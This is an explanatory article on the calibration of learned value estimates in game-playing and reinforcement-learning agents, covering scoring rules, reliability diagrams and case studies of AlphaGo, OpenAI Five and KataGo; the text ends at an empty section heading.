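# Calibration of learned value estimates in game-playing and reinforcement-learning agents

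## What a value estimate predicts, and what it means for one to be calibrated

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward for good results. Many of these agents, including programs that play Go and chess, both choose actions and forecast how well things will turn out. This forecast, called a value estimate, can be a chance of winning, an expected score, or a range of possible scores with a probability for each. Value estimates are calibrated when forecasts of a given size agree with the results that follow them. For example, if an agent outputs 70% in a thousand positions and goes on to win from about 700 of them, its estimates at that level are calibrated. If it wins from only 550, its estimates are too high and therefore not calibrated, even if it plays well.

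### The value of a state

A small game is enough to define the terms. A token starts in the middle of a strip of five squares. White and Black play rounds, and the winner of each round moves the token one square toward their own end. The first player to get the token to their own end square wins the game. When the token is in the middle, White may also double the stakes, so that the next round moves it two squares and decides the game. White wins any given round with probability 0.6.

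The state is the situation at a given moment, here just the token's square. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "never double". The reward is the number the game pays out at each step, say 1 when White wins and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of a state is the average return from it when the agent follows its policy:

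V(s) = E[return | s, policy]

With no discounting (γ = 1), if White always doubles, White wins from the middle with probability 0.6. If White never doubles, White wins the next two rounds with probability 0.36, and with probability 0.48 the players split those rounds and the token returns to the middle. White's probability of winning from the middle is then V = 0.36 + 0.48V, which gives V ≈ 0.69, so White wins more often by never doubling than by always doubling.

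Changing any one of the other assumptions can also change the value. Against an equally strong Black, who wins half the rounds, the middle square is worth 0.50 under either policy. If a loss scores −1 instead of 0, the cautious policy's value is 0.38, though White wins exactly as often as before. With a discount of 0.9 per round, the cautious policy is worth only 0.53, because winning that way takes at least two rounds, and doubling becomes the better choice at 0.60. The same square therefore has five different values, each correct under its own assumptions, and an estimate of "70%" has no meaning unless it comes with the policy used for the rest of the game, the opponent, the reward and the discount.

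In chess, the expected result from a position depends on who is playing. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of seminar notes on predicting chess results, converts an engine's score into an expected result by fitting a curve to human games, and the slope of that curve depends on the players' strength. A lead that a grandmaster nearly always converts into a win gives a club player a lower expected result. To account for this, Lc0 (2023), the project behind the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, added settings that adjust the program's predicted odds for both players' ratings and thinking time. As a rule of thumb, it treats each doubling of thinking time as worth 50 Elo rating points.

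### One number, three numbers, or a distribution

A neural network produces its value estimate through a value head, an output layer that usually sits on top of layers shared with the policy. The simplest kind, a scalar head, outputs one number. Training pairs each state with the return that followed it and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between output and return. The mean return minimises the average squared error, so if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the ideal output is the probability of winning. The same reasoning applies outside games. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also trained a critic, a value network used to evaluate the policy's actions during training. With no discounting, and with the final reward as the training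 target at every point of the answer, the critic's ideal output for an unfinished answer is the probability that it will end up correct. An actual network only approximates this ideal because its capacity and training data are finite.

When a game can end in more than two ways, a scalar head's single number can't show how likely each result is. Chess programs used to count a draw as half a win, which makes the output an expected score. An expected score of 0.5 can mean a certain draw, or an even chance of winning and losing with no chance of a draw. A win-draw-loss (WDL) head instead outputs a separate probability for each result, and the three sum to one. In training, the loss function penalises the network more when it gave a lower probability to the game's actual result. The expected score is the win probability plus half the draw probability, so a WDL output of 395, 324 and 281 per thousand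 gives 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557.

LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) illustrates the gain from predicting wins, draws and losses separately with two drawn games from a computer chess championship. In game 53, the rival engine Stockfish gave an even 0.0 evaluation for every move from move 22 on, while Leela's draw probability stayed below 50% until about move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. In game 71, Leela assigned nearly all the probability to a draw from early on. An expected score near 0.5 would have fit both games. The examples show that the network distinguishes the two kinds of position, but they can't show that its draw probabilities were right, because each game had only one outcome.

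Returns in video games and robot tasks often range over hundreds of values, too many for the three classes of a WDL head. A distributional head outputs a probability distribution over returns. One design divides the range of possible returns into fixed bins and gives a probability to each, and is trained much like a WDL head with more classes. Another outputs quantiles, the levels below which given shares of the returns should fall. For the 90% quantile, a return one point above the estimate adds nine times as much to the training loss as a return one point below it, so the average loss is lowest when 10% of returns exceed the estimate. A distribution distinguishes a state whose return is always 100 from one whose return is 1,000 one time in ten and otherwise 0, although both have a mean of 100. But it doesn't show whether a wide spread comes from chance in the game or from the network having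 seen few similar states.

### Learning from results, or from the next estimate

So far the training target has been the return that actually followed. Such targets are correct when averaged over many games, but each one is very noisy. A single game from White's middle square gives a target of 0 or 1, although the true value is 0.69. The target is also available only once the game is over.

The alternative is bootstrapping, which trains each estimate toward the target R + γV(next state), where V is the network's own current output. This works because true values satisfy the same relation on average. If White never doubles, the square to the right of the middle (White's side) is worth 0.877 and the one to the left is worth 0.415, so the middle square is worth 0.6 × 0.877 + 0.4 × 0.415 = 0.692.

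The advantage of bootstrapping is that a position's value estimate can draw on games that never reached that position. Suppose a chess position X has come up once in training, led by force to position Y, and the game was lost. Y has come up in ten games, of which seven were won. Training on results alone gives X a value of 0. Bootstrapping gives X the value of Y, 0.7, which is clearly the better guess.

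Errors also spread this way. If the network's estimate for White's right-hand square is 0.1 too high, the average target for the middle square is 0.06 too high. Once the middle square's estimate matches that target, the error passed to the left-hand square is about 0.04. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) list this among several reasons why estimates can be very informative about which states are good but still have the wrong numerical scale. Others are data from an outdated policy or environment, and training that stops before information about distant rewards has reached earlier states. If the target also uses the highest of several noisy next-step estimates, the estimates tend to be too high, which is known as overestimation bias.

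A bootstrapped estimate can agree with the estimates for neighbouring states while the whole chain drifts away from the returns. Only a comparison with outcomes will reveal this drift. Even so, values can be well or badly calibrated whether they are trained by bootstrapping or on results.

### Calibration against outcomes

For a single-number estimate, calibration is the condition

E[outcome | prediction = v] = v

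for every v that the agent outputs. Take all the states with a prediction of 0.7, average what happened next, and the answer should be 0.7. The condition groups states by the prediction alone. It doesn't require the estimate to be right in each of them: a group at 0.6 may consist half of positions with a true chance of 0.8 and half of positions with a true chance of 0.4.

Calibration therefore depends on both the estimator and the population of states. If a new opponent steers the game so that three quarters of the positions rated 0.6 are of the weaker kind, the agent now wins from positions with that rating 50% of the time, even though the network hasn't changed. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets.

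A WDL head needs the condition for each class: when the predicted chance of a draw is 0.3, 30% of the games should be drawn, and likewise for wins and losses. Even this falls short of the strictest standard, under which results should match the whole forecast among states that received the same three numbers. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove that notions of calibration which coincide for two outcomes come apart when there are three. Their counterexample carries over to chess if one reads its three outcomes as loss, draw and win. Three sorts of position turn up equally often:

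| Forecast (loss, draw, win) | What happens (loss, draw, win) |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

If we tested only this head's win probabilities, they would look perfectly calibrated. Positions with a predicted win probability of 0.25 are of two kinds, one won 40% of the time and the other 10%, which averages to 25%. Those with a predicted 0.50 are won half the time. The loss probabilities are also calibrated when tested alone. But positions with a predicted draw probability of 0.25 are drawn only 10% of the time, and those with a predicted 0.50 are drawn 80% of the time. The expected score is also wrong for positions in the top row, which have a forecast score of 0.375 and an actual average of 0.45.

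The usual test for a full distribution of returns is coverage. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) defines it through quantiles. The outcome should fall at or below the predicted 90% quantile in 90% of cases, at or below the 50% quantile in half of them, and so on for every level. When returns cluster on a few values, as game scores do, the test needs a randomised tie-break. It is also weaker than it looks, because it pools all states. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the outcome's mean varies from case to case, and the outcome has variance 1 around that mean. A forecaster who can see the mean and issues a narrow distribution around it gets perfect coverage, but so does one who can't see it and issues the same wide distribution every time.

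### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. It groups predictions by size and plots one point per group, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and points below it mark predictions that were too high. The diagram also works for scores, with the average return in place of the frequency. The choice of groups can change the diagram substantially, and Gneiting and Resin prefer to fit the best curve that never decreases, so that the data determine the groups.

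A single number is more useful than a diagram for comparing agents. One such number is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who outputs f when the true chance is p gets an average score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f = p. The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, so no forecaster can remove it.

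The score splits into three parts. Let f be the prediction in a group, o the frequency observed there, and ō the frequency over all cases. Then, averaging over groups in proportion to their size,

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Despite its name, reliability is better when it is lower, and zero is perfect. Resolution measures how far the predictions separate states whose outcomes differ. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends on the games, not the forecaster. The decomposition is exact when all predictions within each group are equal.

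Take 1,000 positions with three different predictions:

| Predicted chance of winning | Positions | Won | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 |

The agent won 575 games in all, so ō is 0.575 and uncertainty is 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.2444. Reliability is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00475. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.225² + 0.3 × 0.025² + 0.3 × 0.325² = 0.0521. The Brier score is 0.00475 − 0.0521 + 0.2444, or 0.197.

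In these figures, miscalibration adds surprisingly little to the Brier score. The agent is ten percentage points overconfident in its best positions, which would be obvious on a reliability diagram. That error accounts for most of the reliability term, but the whole term is less than 0.005. Because the Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and the luck of the game, an agent can easily get a respectable total despite a systematic error at the top of the range. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent's "90%" is accurate has to look at the reliability term and, more importantly, at each group separately.

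A constant forecast of 0.575 in every position has a reliability of exactly zero, which means it is perfectly calibrated. But its resolution is also zero, so it is of no use in choosing a move, and its Brier score is 0.2444, much worse than the overconfident agent's. Malik and colleagues make the same point about models that assign an average probability to every event, and say predictions should be sharp (close to 0 or 1) as well as calibrated. They also prove that averages computed from a calibrated model are correct over the whole population of cases, but the constant forecast has that property too.

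The overconfident agent is easy to improve by recalibration, which fits a map from its outputs to the observed frequencies. Here the map changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.25, lowering the Brier score to 0.192. Recalibration can't lower the score any further. As van der Laan and Kallus show for value estimates in general, a correction that uses only the original estimate can fix its scale but can't add information the estimate lacks.

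### Good rankings from bad numbers

To choose an action, an agent only needs to give better options higher numbers. If it halves all its estimates, it will pick the same moves. The Buffalo notes point out that a chess engine can transform its scores in any way that keeps the moves in order, so its playing strength doesn't guarantee that the scores track winning chances.

Researchers measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues scored nine checkpoints of their mathematics critic on answers from ten stages of training. The critic ranked answers very well, and its AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 as it trained. Yet the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across checkpoints. If the critic's outputs were probabilities,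 the best cut-off would stay near 0.5 and could never exceed 1.

A high AUC can also come from recognizing hard problems rather than from telling good attempts at a problem from bad ones. After only 256 tokens (word fragments) of an answer, the same critic's estimates separated eventual successes from failures with an AUC of 0.958, largely because the critic had learned which problems were harder. When Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the ranking was close to chance at 256 tokens and reached 0.84 only at 4,096. The comparison within a problem is the relevant one for choosing between two continuations of one answer, or two moves in one position.

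A critic can also get worse at ranking new data as training continues. The robot-learning paper *Mulligan* (2026) reports separate checks of how well its critics distinguished successes from failures and how well they predicted returns. In one marker-insertion task, further training raised a critic's AUC on its training data to 1.000, but its AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on one block of data excluded from training and from 0.910 to 0.862 on another.

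An agent choosing directly between two positions only needs to rank them correctly, but an agent that averages over uncertain futures also needs the values themselves to be accurate. Suppose one move leads to a position with a winning chance of 0.6, and another leads with equal probability to a position with a chance of 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. The first move is better. If the agent's estimates are the squares of the true chances, it still ranks every position correctly, but it scores the first move at 0.36 and the second at 0.425, so it chooses the second. Malik and colleagues argue for similar reasons that calibration matters much more than sharpness for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In their example, an action leads to a good state (reward 1) 80% of the time and otherwise to a bad one (reward −1). A model that puts the chance of the good state at 60% computes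 an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6. A person reading the estimates also needs accurate values, since an estimate of 0.9 is of little help if it means only "higher than 0.8".

### One game, one result

Evidence about calibration is scarcer than it seems. The Buffalo notes take over 100,000 chess positions from games between players rated about 2000, sort them by engine score into blocks of 100, and plot the average result of each block. The averages follow a smooth S-shaped curve almost perfectly. The notes call this a statistical "swiz" because the plot treats positions from the same game as independent, though they share one result.

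In the worked example, the agent won from 80% of the 400 positions it rated 0.9. If the positions came from 400 different games, a calibrated agent would win about 360 of them, with a standard deviation of 6, so winning only 320 would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. If they came from ten games with 40 positions each, the agent won eight games and lost two. An agent with a 90% chance of winning each game would win eight or fewer about 26% of the time.

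Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. The result is the effective count. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies the formula to professional esports, where each round within a half has its own winner and ρ is only about 0.074. Even with so little correlation, 15 rounds are equivalent to about 7.3 independent ones. Positions from one game that all received the same prediction have ρ = 1, so 40 of them count as one observation.

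Giving every position in a game the same result loses less information when a model learns from many different positions. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) uses a toy version of American football in which the ball moves at random, so the true chance of winning can be calculated for every state. A standard machine-learning model fitted to 4,101 simulated games of 56 plays each was as accurate as one fitted to 56% as many plays with independent results. Keeping all the plays was still far better than keeping one per game, because the plays cover different situations.

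The effect on error bars was larger. When Brill and colleagues computed 90% confidence intervals by resampling individual plays, as though each play had its own result, the intervals contained the true chance only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and resampling games and then plays within them raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to widen the intervals to an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when resampling individual plays, and they could tune the width only because they knew the true chances. Their study is about fitting a model rather than testing one, but positions from the same game are also dependent in a calibration test, so error bars that ignore this will be too narrow there too.

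Unlike a football analyst, someone studying a game program can set up the same position many times and let the agent play on from it. The average result of these rollouts estimates the position's true value for that policy and that opponent. If the true chance of winning is 0.7, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 2.3 with 400. A five-game match against a human champion provides only five results, however many positions the program evaluates during play.

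## AlphaGo and OpenAI Five: predicted chances of winning in public matches

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It lost the fourth game after a mistake that its estimated chance of winning did not reflect until about eight moves later. Two years later OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, reported an estimated chance of winning before each of three games against strong human players. Both systems had learned to estimate their chances largely by playing against themselves, so in the public matches they had to make these estimates for opponents they had not faced in training.

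### Training AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo's value network output a single number from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). An output of v corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + v)/2, so 0.4 means 70%. Ideally the network would predict the result of perfect play by both sides, but nobody can compute that for Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) instead trained it to predict who wins when AlphaGo's strongest policy network, a separate network that chooses moves, plays both sides to the end. The output therefore estimates the chance of winning when two copies of that policy play each other, rather than when AlphaGo plays a human.

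AlphaGo's developers first trained its value network on human games from KGS, an internet Go server. The full collection held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong amateurs. The network overfitted: its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the collection had about 180 positions for every independent result. The network could therefore lower its training error by memorising who won each game, which did not help it predict the results of new games.

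Silver and colleagues fixed the problem by generating over 30 million games of self-play and keeping one position from each. For each game, they drew a random number U between 1 and 450. A policy trained to imitate human players made the first U − 1 moves, the next move was random, and the strongest policy finished the game for both sides. They kept only the position right after the random move and labelled it with the game's result. The imitation policy and the random move made the positions more varied. Because the strongest policy played every move after the saved position, the labels were still correct on average for that policy. The error was now 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, which narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.008.

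In Brill and colleagues' football simulations, keeping every play worked better than keeping one per game, but the number of games was fixed. DeepMind could generate as many games as its computers allowed, so it could keep one position per game and discard the rest.

Silver and colleagues examined how the value network's accuracy changed over a game. They grouped positions from human expert games by the number of moves played, from about move 15 to beyond move 285, and in each group compared the network's squared error with that of the mean result of 100 rollouts. Grouping by stage makes the comparison fairer because more is undecided in early positions, so some of the error there is unavoidable. The value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts by AlphaGo's fast policy, a crude one that picks a move in two millionths of a second. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts by the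 strongest policy, while using 15,000 times less computation. The comparison with the strongest policy is more informative because its rollouts directly estimate what the network had learned to predict.

None of these figures measures calibration, since squared error also depends on resolution and on how unpredictable the results are. The scale of the published errors is also unclear. If results are counted as −1 and 1, always forecasting an even game gives a squared error of 1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* divides its errors by four when plotting them, which puts the constant forecast at 0.25, and lists the older 0.19 and 0.37 in a table beside its own results. If the older figures are on that scale too, the network trained on human games did worse on new games than a constant 50% forecast would have.

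The same table shows that a network can avoid overfitting without being limited to one position per game. A newer network trained on whole KGS games had errors of 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games. It learned to predict moves and results together, and its training gave the error in the result only a hundredth of the usual weight, so memorising winners did little to reduce the training loss.

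### AlphaGo Zero's resignation rule

During a game, AlphaGo refined its estimate by searching ahead. Each simulation followed a path of moves from the current position until it reached a position the search had not yet evaluated. AlphaGo scored that position by averaging the value network's output with the result of one fast rollout, then added the score to the running average of every move on the path. Later simulations favoured moves with a high average score and moves to which the policy network assigned a high probability, though the policy network's influence on a move shrank as the move was visited more often. After the search, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

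AlphaGo resigned when the average value for its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning. This rule is sensible only if low estimates are reliable, and the 2016 paper reports no check of how many resigned games AlphaGo could still have won.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned entirely from self-play, had such a check built into its training. To save computing time, a player resigned once the search values of the position and of its best move were both below a threshold. Silver and colleagues turned this rule off in 10% of self-play games, let the program play to the end, and measured how often a player that would have resigned went on to win. The training system then set the threshold automatically to keep these false positives below 5%.

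Playing games on past the resignation threshold tests the calibration of low estimates. Suppose the threshold is an estimated 5% chance of winning. If the estimates are accurate when they first fall below it, at most 5% of the players who reach it should recover and win. If 12% do, the low estimates are too pessimistic, and the threshold has to be lowered. The test also avoids the problem of many positions sharing one result, because it counts only whether the player who would have resigned won the game. AlphaGo Zero produced self-play games in batches of 25,000, so about 2,500 per batch ran to the end, more independent games than most calibration tests have. If nearly all of these included a point where one side would have resigned, the standard error on a 5% rate would be about 0.4 percentage points.

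This guarantee is limited, however, because the rule corrects the threshold but not the estimates. If an output of 2% meant a 5% chance, the threshold would settle near 2% and satisfy the rule, but the output would still be wrong. The paper gives the 5% limit but not the resulting thresholds, so readers can't tell how far apart the two were. The rule also covers only lopsided positions. It has some bearing on very high estimates, since a 5% chance for one player is a 95% chance for the other, but none on estimates of 60% or 70%. All the games were self-play, so they don't show what a low estimate means against other opponents.

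### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee in 2016 had a larger value network than the one described above. DeepMind trained it on fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself, and repeated the process several times. Its estimates were therefore for games played by a stronger player than the policy network alone, but still against itself.

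AlphaGo had won the first three games and was ahead in the fourth when Lee played an unexpected move, number 78. AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but its estimated chance of winning was near 70% at that point and fell only around move 87. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave this account on Twitter, and Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer for the first* (2016) quotes the post in which he dated the mistake. During the game, Hassabis had written that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87". According to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*, he later corrected the number to 79 and explained that words such as "thought" referred only to the output of the value network. Lee won the game. AlphaGo won the fifth, which Hassabis described as close until the very end in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

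The delay shows that the value network overestimated AlphaGo's chances right after the mistake, since accurate estimates would have dropped at once. Searching ahead did not correct the error. A search average falls only when simulations reach positions that the network or the rollouts score as bad, and AlphaGo's search spent few simulations on moves to which the policy network gave a low probability. The search could thus leave a strong but unusual continuation almost unexamined while the average reflected Lee's weaker options. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in a talk that June that the networks had failed to guide the search to the right continuation after move 78. By move 87 the players had made eight more moves, so the search started closer to the positions in which Lee's advantage was plain.

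Self-play can hide this kind of error during training. If AlphaGo also misses the refutation when it plays Lee's side, the player who made the mistake often goes on to win. The network therefore learns a high value for the position, which is correct for games between two copies of AlphaGo but too high against an opponent who finds the refutation. It isn't publicly known whether this happened in game 4 or whether the network was just inaccurate. Later Go programs have given near-certain values to positions they misread.

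A calibrated program loses 30% of the games in which its estimated chance of winning is 70%, so Game 4 is not evidence that AlphaGo's estimates were miscalibrated. The estimate may instead have lacked resolution, meaning that it failed to separate a bad position from good ones. This distinction makes little difference to someone watching the game, because the estimate was most misleading right after AlphaGo made the decisive error.

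### OpenAI Five's win-probability output

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, one per hero. Its critic predicted a discounted reward that included rewards for killing enemy heroes and collecting resources, so its output wasn't a chance of winning. In late June 2018, OpenAI added a separate win-probability output so that the developers could see what the system was predicting (OpenAI, 2018).

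Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* how to train such an output on fragments of games. Their training system cut each game into segments of about 30 seconds, and only the last segment contained the result. They labelled every moment in that segment 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In all earlier segments, the label was the network's own forecast at the end of the segment. With this method, called bootstrapping, the result of a 45-minute game has to pass back through about 90 segments before it affects the forecast for the first frame.

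Other outputs predicted whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Berner and colleagues discounted these predictions over a two-minute horizon and warn that they are not calibrated probabilities. With this discount, an event certain to happen in exactly two minutes gets an output of about 0.37. The win-probability output had no discount, so one can at least read it as a probability.

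The developers soon began using the win forecast to choose heroes as well. A game of Dota 2 begins with a draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes, and the combination matters a great deal. From a pool of 18 heroes, there are about 11 million ways to form two teams of five. In a week, OpenAI built an artificial first frame for each of these matchups, recorded the forecast, and wrote a search for the best pick at each turn of the draft.

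OpenAI Five had trained by playing against current and older versions of itself, with randomly assigned heroes. A forecast of 95% therefore meant that the system should win 95% of games with its line-up if something like another copy of itself played the other one. The forecast did not account for who the human players were. Because the draft search looked for high forecasts, it also tended to pick line-ups whose forecasts were too high. Overestimation bias in training arises in the same way.

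### Three forecasts, three results

On August 5, 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of former professionals and other very strong players. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players* reported that OpenAI Five posted its first-frame win forecasts in the game's public chat.

| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
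| 1 | Its own draft search | 95% | Won in 21:37 |
| 2 | Its own draft search | 76.2% | Won in 24:53 |
| 3 | The audience, trying to make it lose | 2.9% | Lost in 35:47 |

The forecasts were on the right side all three times, and in game 1 human observers had thought the line-ups about even. If the forecasts were accurate and the games independent, the probability of this exact set of results was

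0.95 × 0.762 × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 0.70

A forecaster who gave 90%, 90% and 10% would have assigned the same results a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. These forecasts fit the results slightly better, even though they give a lower chance of winning game 1 and more than three times the chance of winning game 3. Three games are too few to distinguish the two sets of forecasts. A forecaster who gave 50% every time would have assigned the results a probability of 0.125, so there is some evidence that the output was better than a coin flip, but hardly any about whether "95%" meant 95%. Distinguishing a true win rate of 95% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 150 games with a 95% forecast.

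OpenAI Five may also have won the two games simply because it was the stronger team, in which case it could have won with even line-ups. But the third game suggests that line-ups mattered, since the same players beat OpenAI Five after the audience picked its heroes.

During that third game, the forecast rose from 2.9% to 17% before OpenAI Five lost. A calibrated forecast should occasionally rise this much before a loss. The system should win about 17% of the games in which the forecast reaches 17%, but only 2.9% of all games that start with a 2.9% forecast. The forecast can therefore reach 17% in at most 0.029/0.17 of those games, or about one in six.

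### The losses at The International

Later that month OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in Vancouver. It lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming in about 51 minutes and then to a group of Chinese star players in 45 minutes. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the system had "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

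OpenAI Five's win-probability output was not working properly during its two losses, so what it displayed then can't count for or against its calibration. The writer gwern, in an online discussion of the matches, quotes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that the output "had a regression" and that there was no reliable data from it. Brockman thought this was probably because the team had stopped training the output in order to put more effort into gameplay.

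The episode shows how easily such an output goes out of date. In the week before the matches, OpenAI changed the training rules. Each hero had previously had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, but now the whole team shared one courier that opponents could kill. The old rule had allowed OpenAI Five to attack almost without pause, because healing items kept arriving. A forecast learned under that rule was based on a game that the agents no longer played, and their policy was changing too. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses. But a policy can adapt to a new rule while an output that has stopped learning still reflects the old one, and the agents' play would not reveal the mismatch.

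The staff's expectations fit the results better. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the team, told Synced (2018) that before the paiN game most of the staff had put the chance of winning at only 30% to 40%. If that range had applied to both games, the probability of two losses would have been between 0.36 and 0.49. The staff could take into account that these opponents were much stronger than the ones in early August, but the output could not reflect this.

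### The 2019 match and the missing test

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then the pool had grown to 17 heroes, which allowed about 4.9 million matchups. When OG made its first pick in game 1, the forecast for OpenAI Five rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The pick was Earthshaker, according to The Game Haus (2019). Berner and colleagues note elsewhere that their agent gave this hero a low rating because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's skills. At least some of the 12-point rise may therefore reflect how badly OpenAI Five played Earthshaker, which is little guide to the chances of a world-champion team that knew how to use the hero.

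Berner and colleagues plot the forecast throughout that game. It dropped at about five minutes, when OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's heroes. A second agent, Rerun, which was trained from scratch, also produced forecasts for a replay of the game. Its forecasts converged on the original agent's as it trained. So the forecasts are reproducible, and they respond to events that a human player would also find important. But this doesn't establish that they are calibrated, because both agents learned from self-play with much the same method and could share the same errors, and a single game provides only one result to compare with the forecasts.

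The paper's only remark on calibration is that the training method produces these outputs "to a degree of calibration and accuracy". It includes no reliability diagram, Brier score or tally of forecasts against results to support this.

OpenAI had enough data to test the calibration of OpenAI Five's predicted chances of winning. Over four days in April 2019, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against the public and won 7,215 (99.4%). In 3,140 of those wins, the human side abandoned the game, sometimes right after the draft. Excluding these, OpenAI Five won 99.0% of 4,117 games. The network could produce a forecast from the first frame of each game, and comparing these forecasts with the results would have taken little work. With so many games, an error of even two or three percentage points in the average forecast would have been noticeable.

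The output would probably have done badly on the test. In a game between two copies of OpenAI Five, the two sides' chances add up to 100%, so with random line-ups the average forecast should be near 50%. Good drafting raises that average, but it would reach 99% only if drafting produced almost unbeatable line-ups in nearly every game. More likely, the opening forecasts were far too low for games against the public, because they estimated the chance of beating an opponent as strong as OpenAI Five.

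## KataGo: near-certain values in positions it misreads

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Outside researchers can run it on any position, and they have found some in which its estimated chance of winning is above 99% even though its opponent is about to win.

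### Win rate, score and predicted error

KataGo's network has several output heads, described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The main value head outputs the probability that the player to move will win. It is trained on the results of self-play games with a cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual result. Like squared error, cross-entropy is lowest on average when the output equals the true chance, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1%, and 6.9 when p is 0.1%.

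Each game supplies only one result, so Wu looked for ways to learn more about value from the same amount of computation. One was to play more games. KataGo searched only briefly on three quarters of the turns in the main training run, so each game took less computation, and the run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days. The other was to train extra heads on the final owner of each point on the board and the winning margin. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows which part of the board was responsible, which the result alone doesn't.

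The score head gives a probability to every possible final margin. Wu trains it with two losses. The first is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability given to the actual margin. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it penalizes near misses less. If a game ends in a 5-point win, the second loss (before weighting) is 1 for a forecast that puts all its probability on 6 points and 35 for one that puts it all on 40 points.

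Wu later added an output that predicts the network's own error. According to KataGo's methods document, the network forecasts a weighted average of the values that the search will produce over the coming turns, with a mean horizon of about six turns on a full-size board. The error output predicts the squared difference between that forecast and the actual average. Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, the search has given less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error and more to those with a low one. This and another change to the search made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger. Wu checked positions by hand and found that the predicted error is low in calm positions, spikes when a fight breaks out and falls again once the fight is settled.

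The error output is limited because its target comes from KataGo's own search a few turns later, not from the result of the game. If the search misreads a position for the next forty moves, the forecast and its target will agree, and the correct error prediction will be close to zero.

### What the win rate refers to

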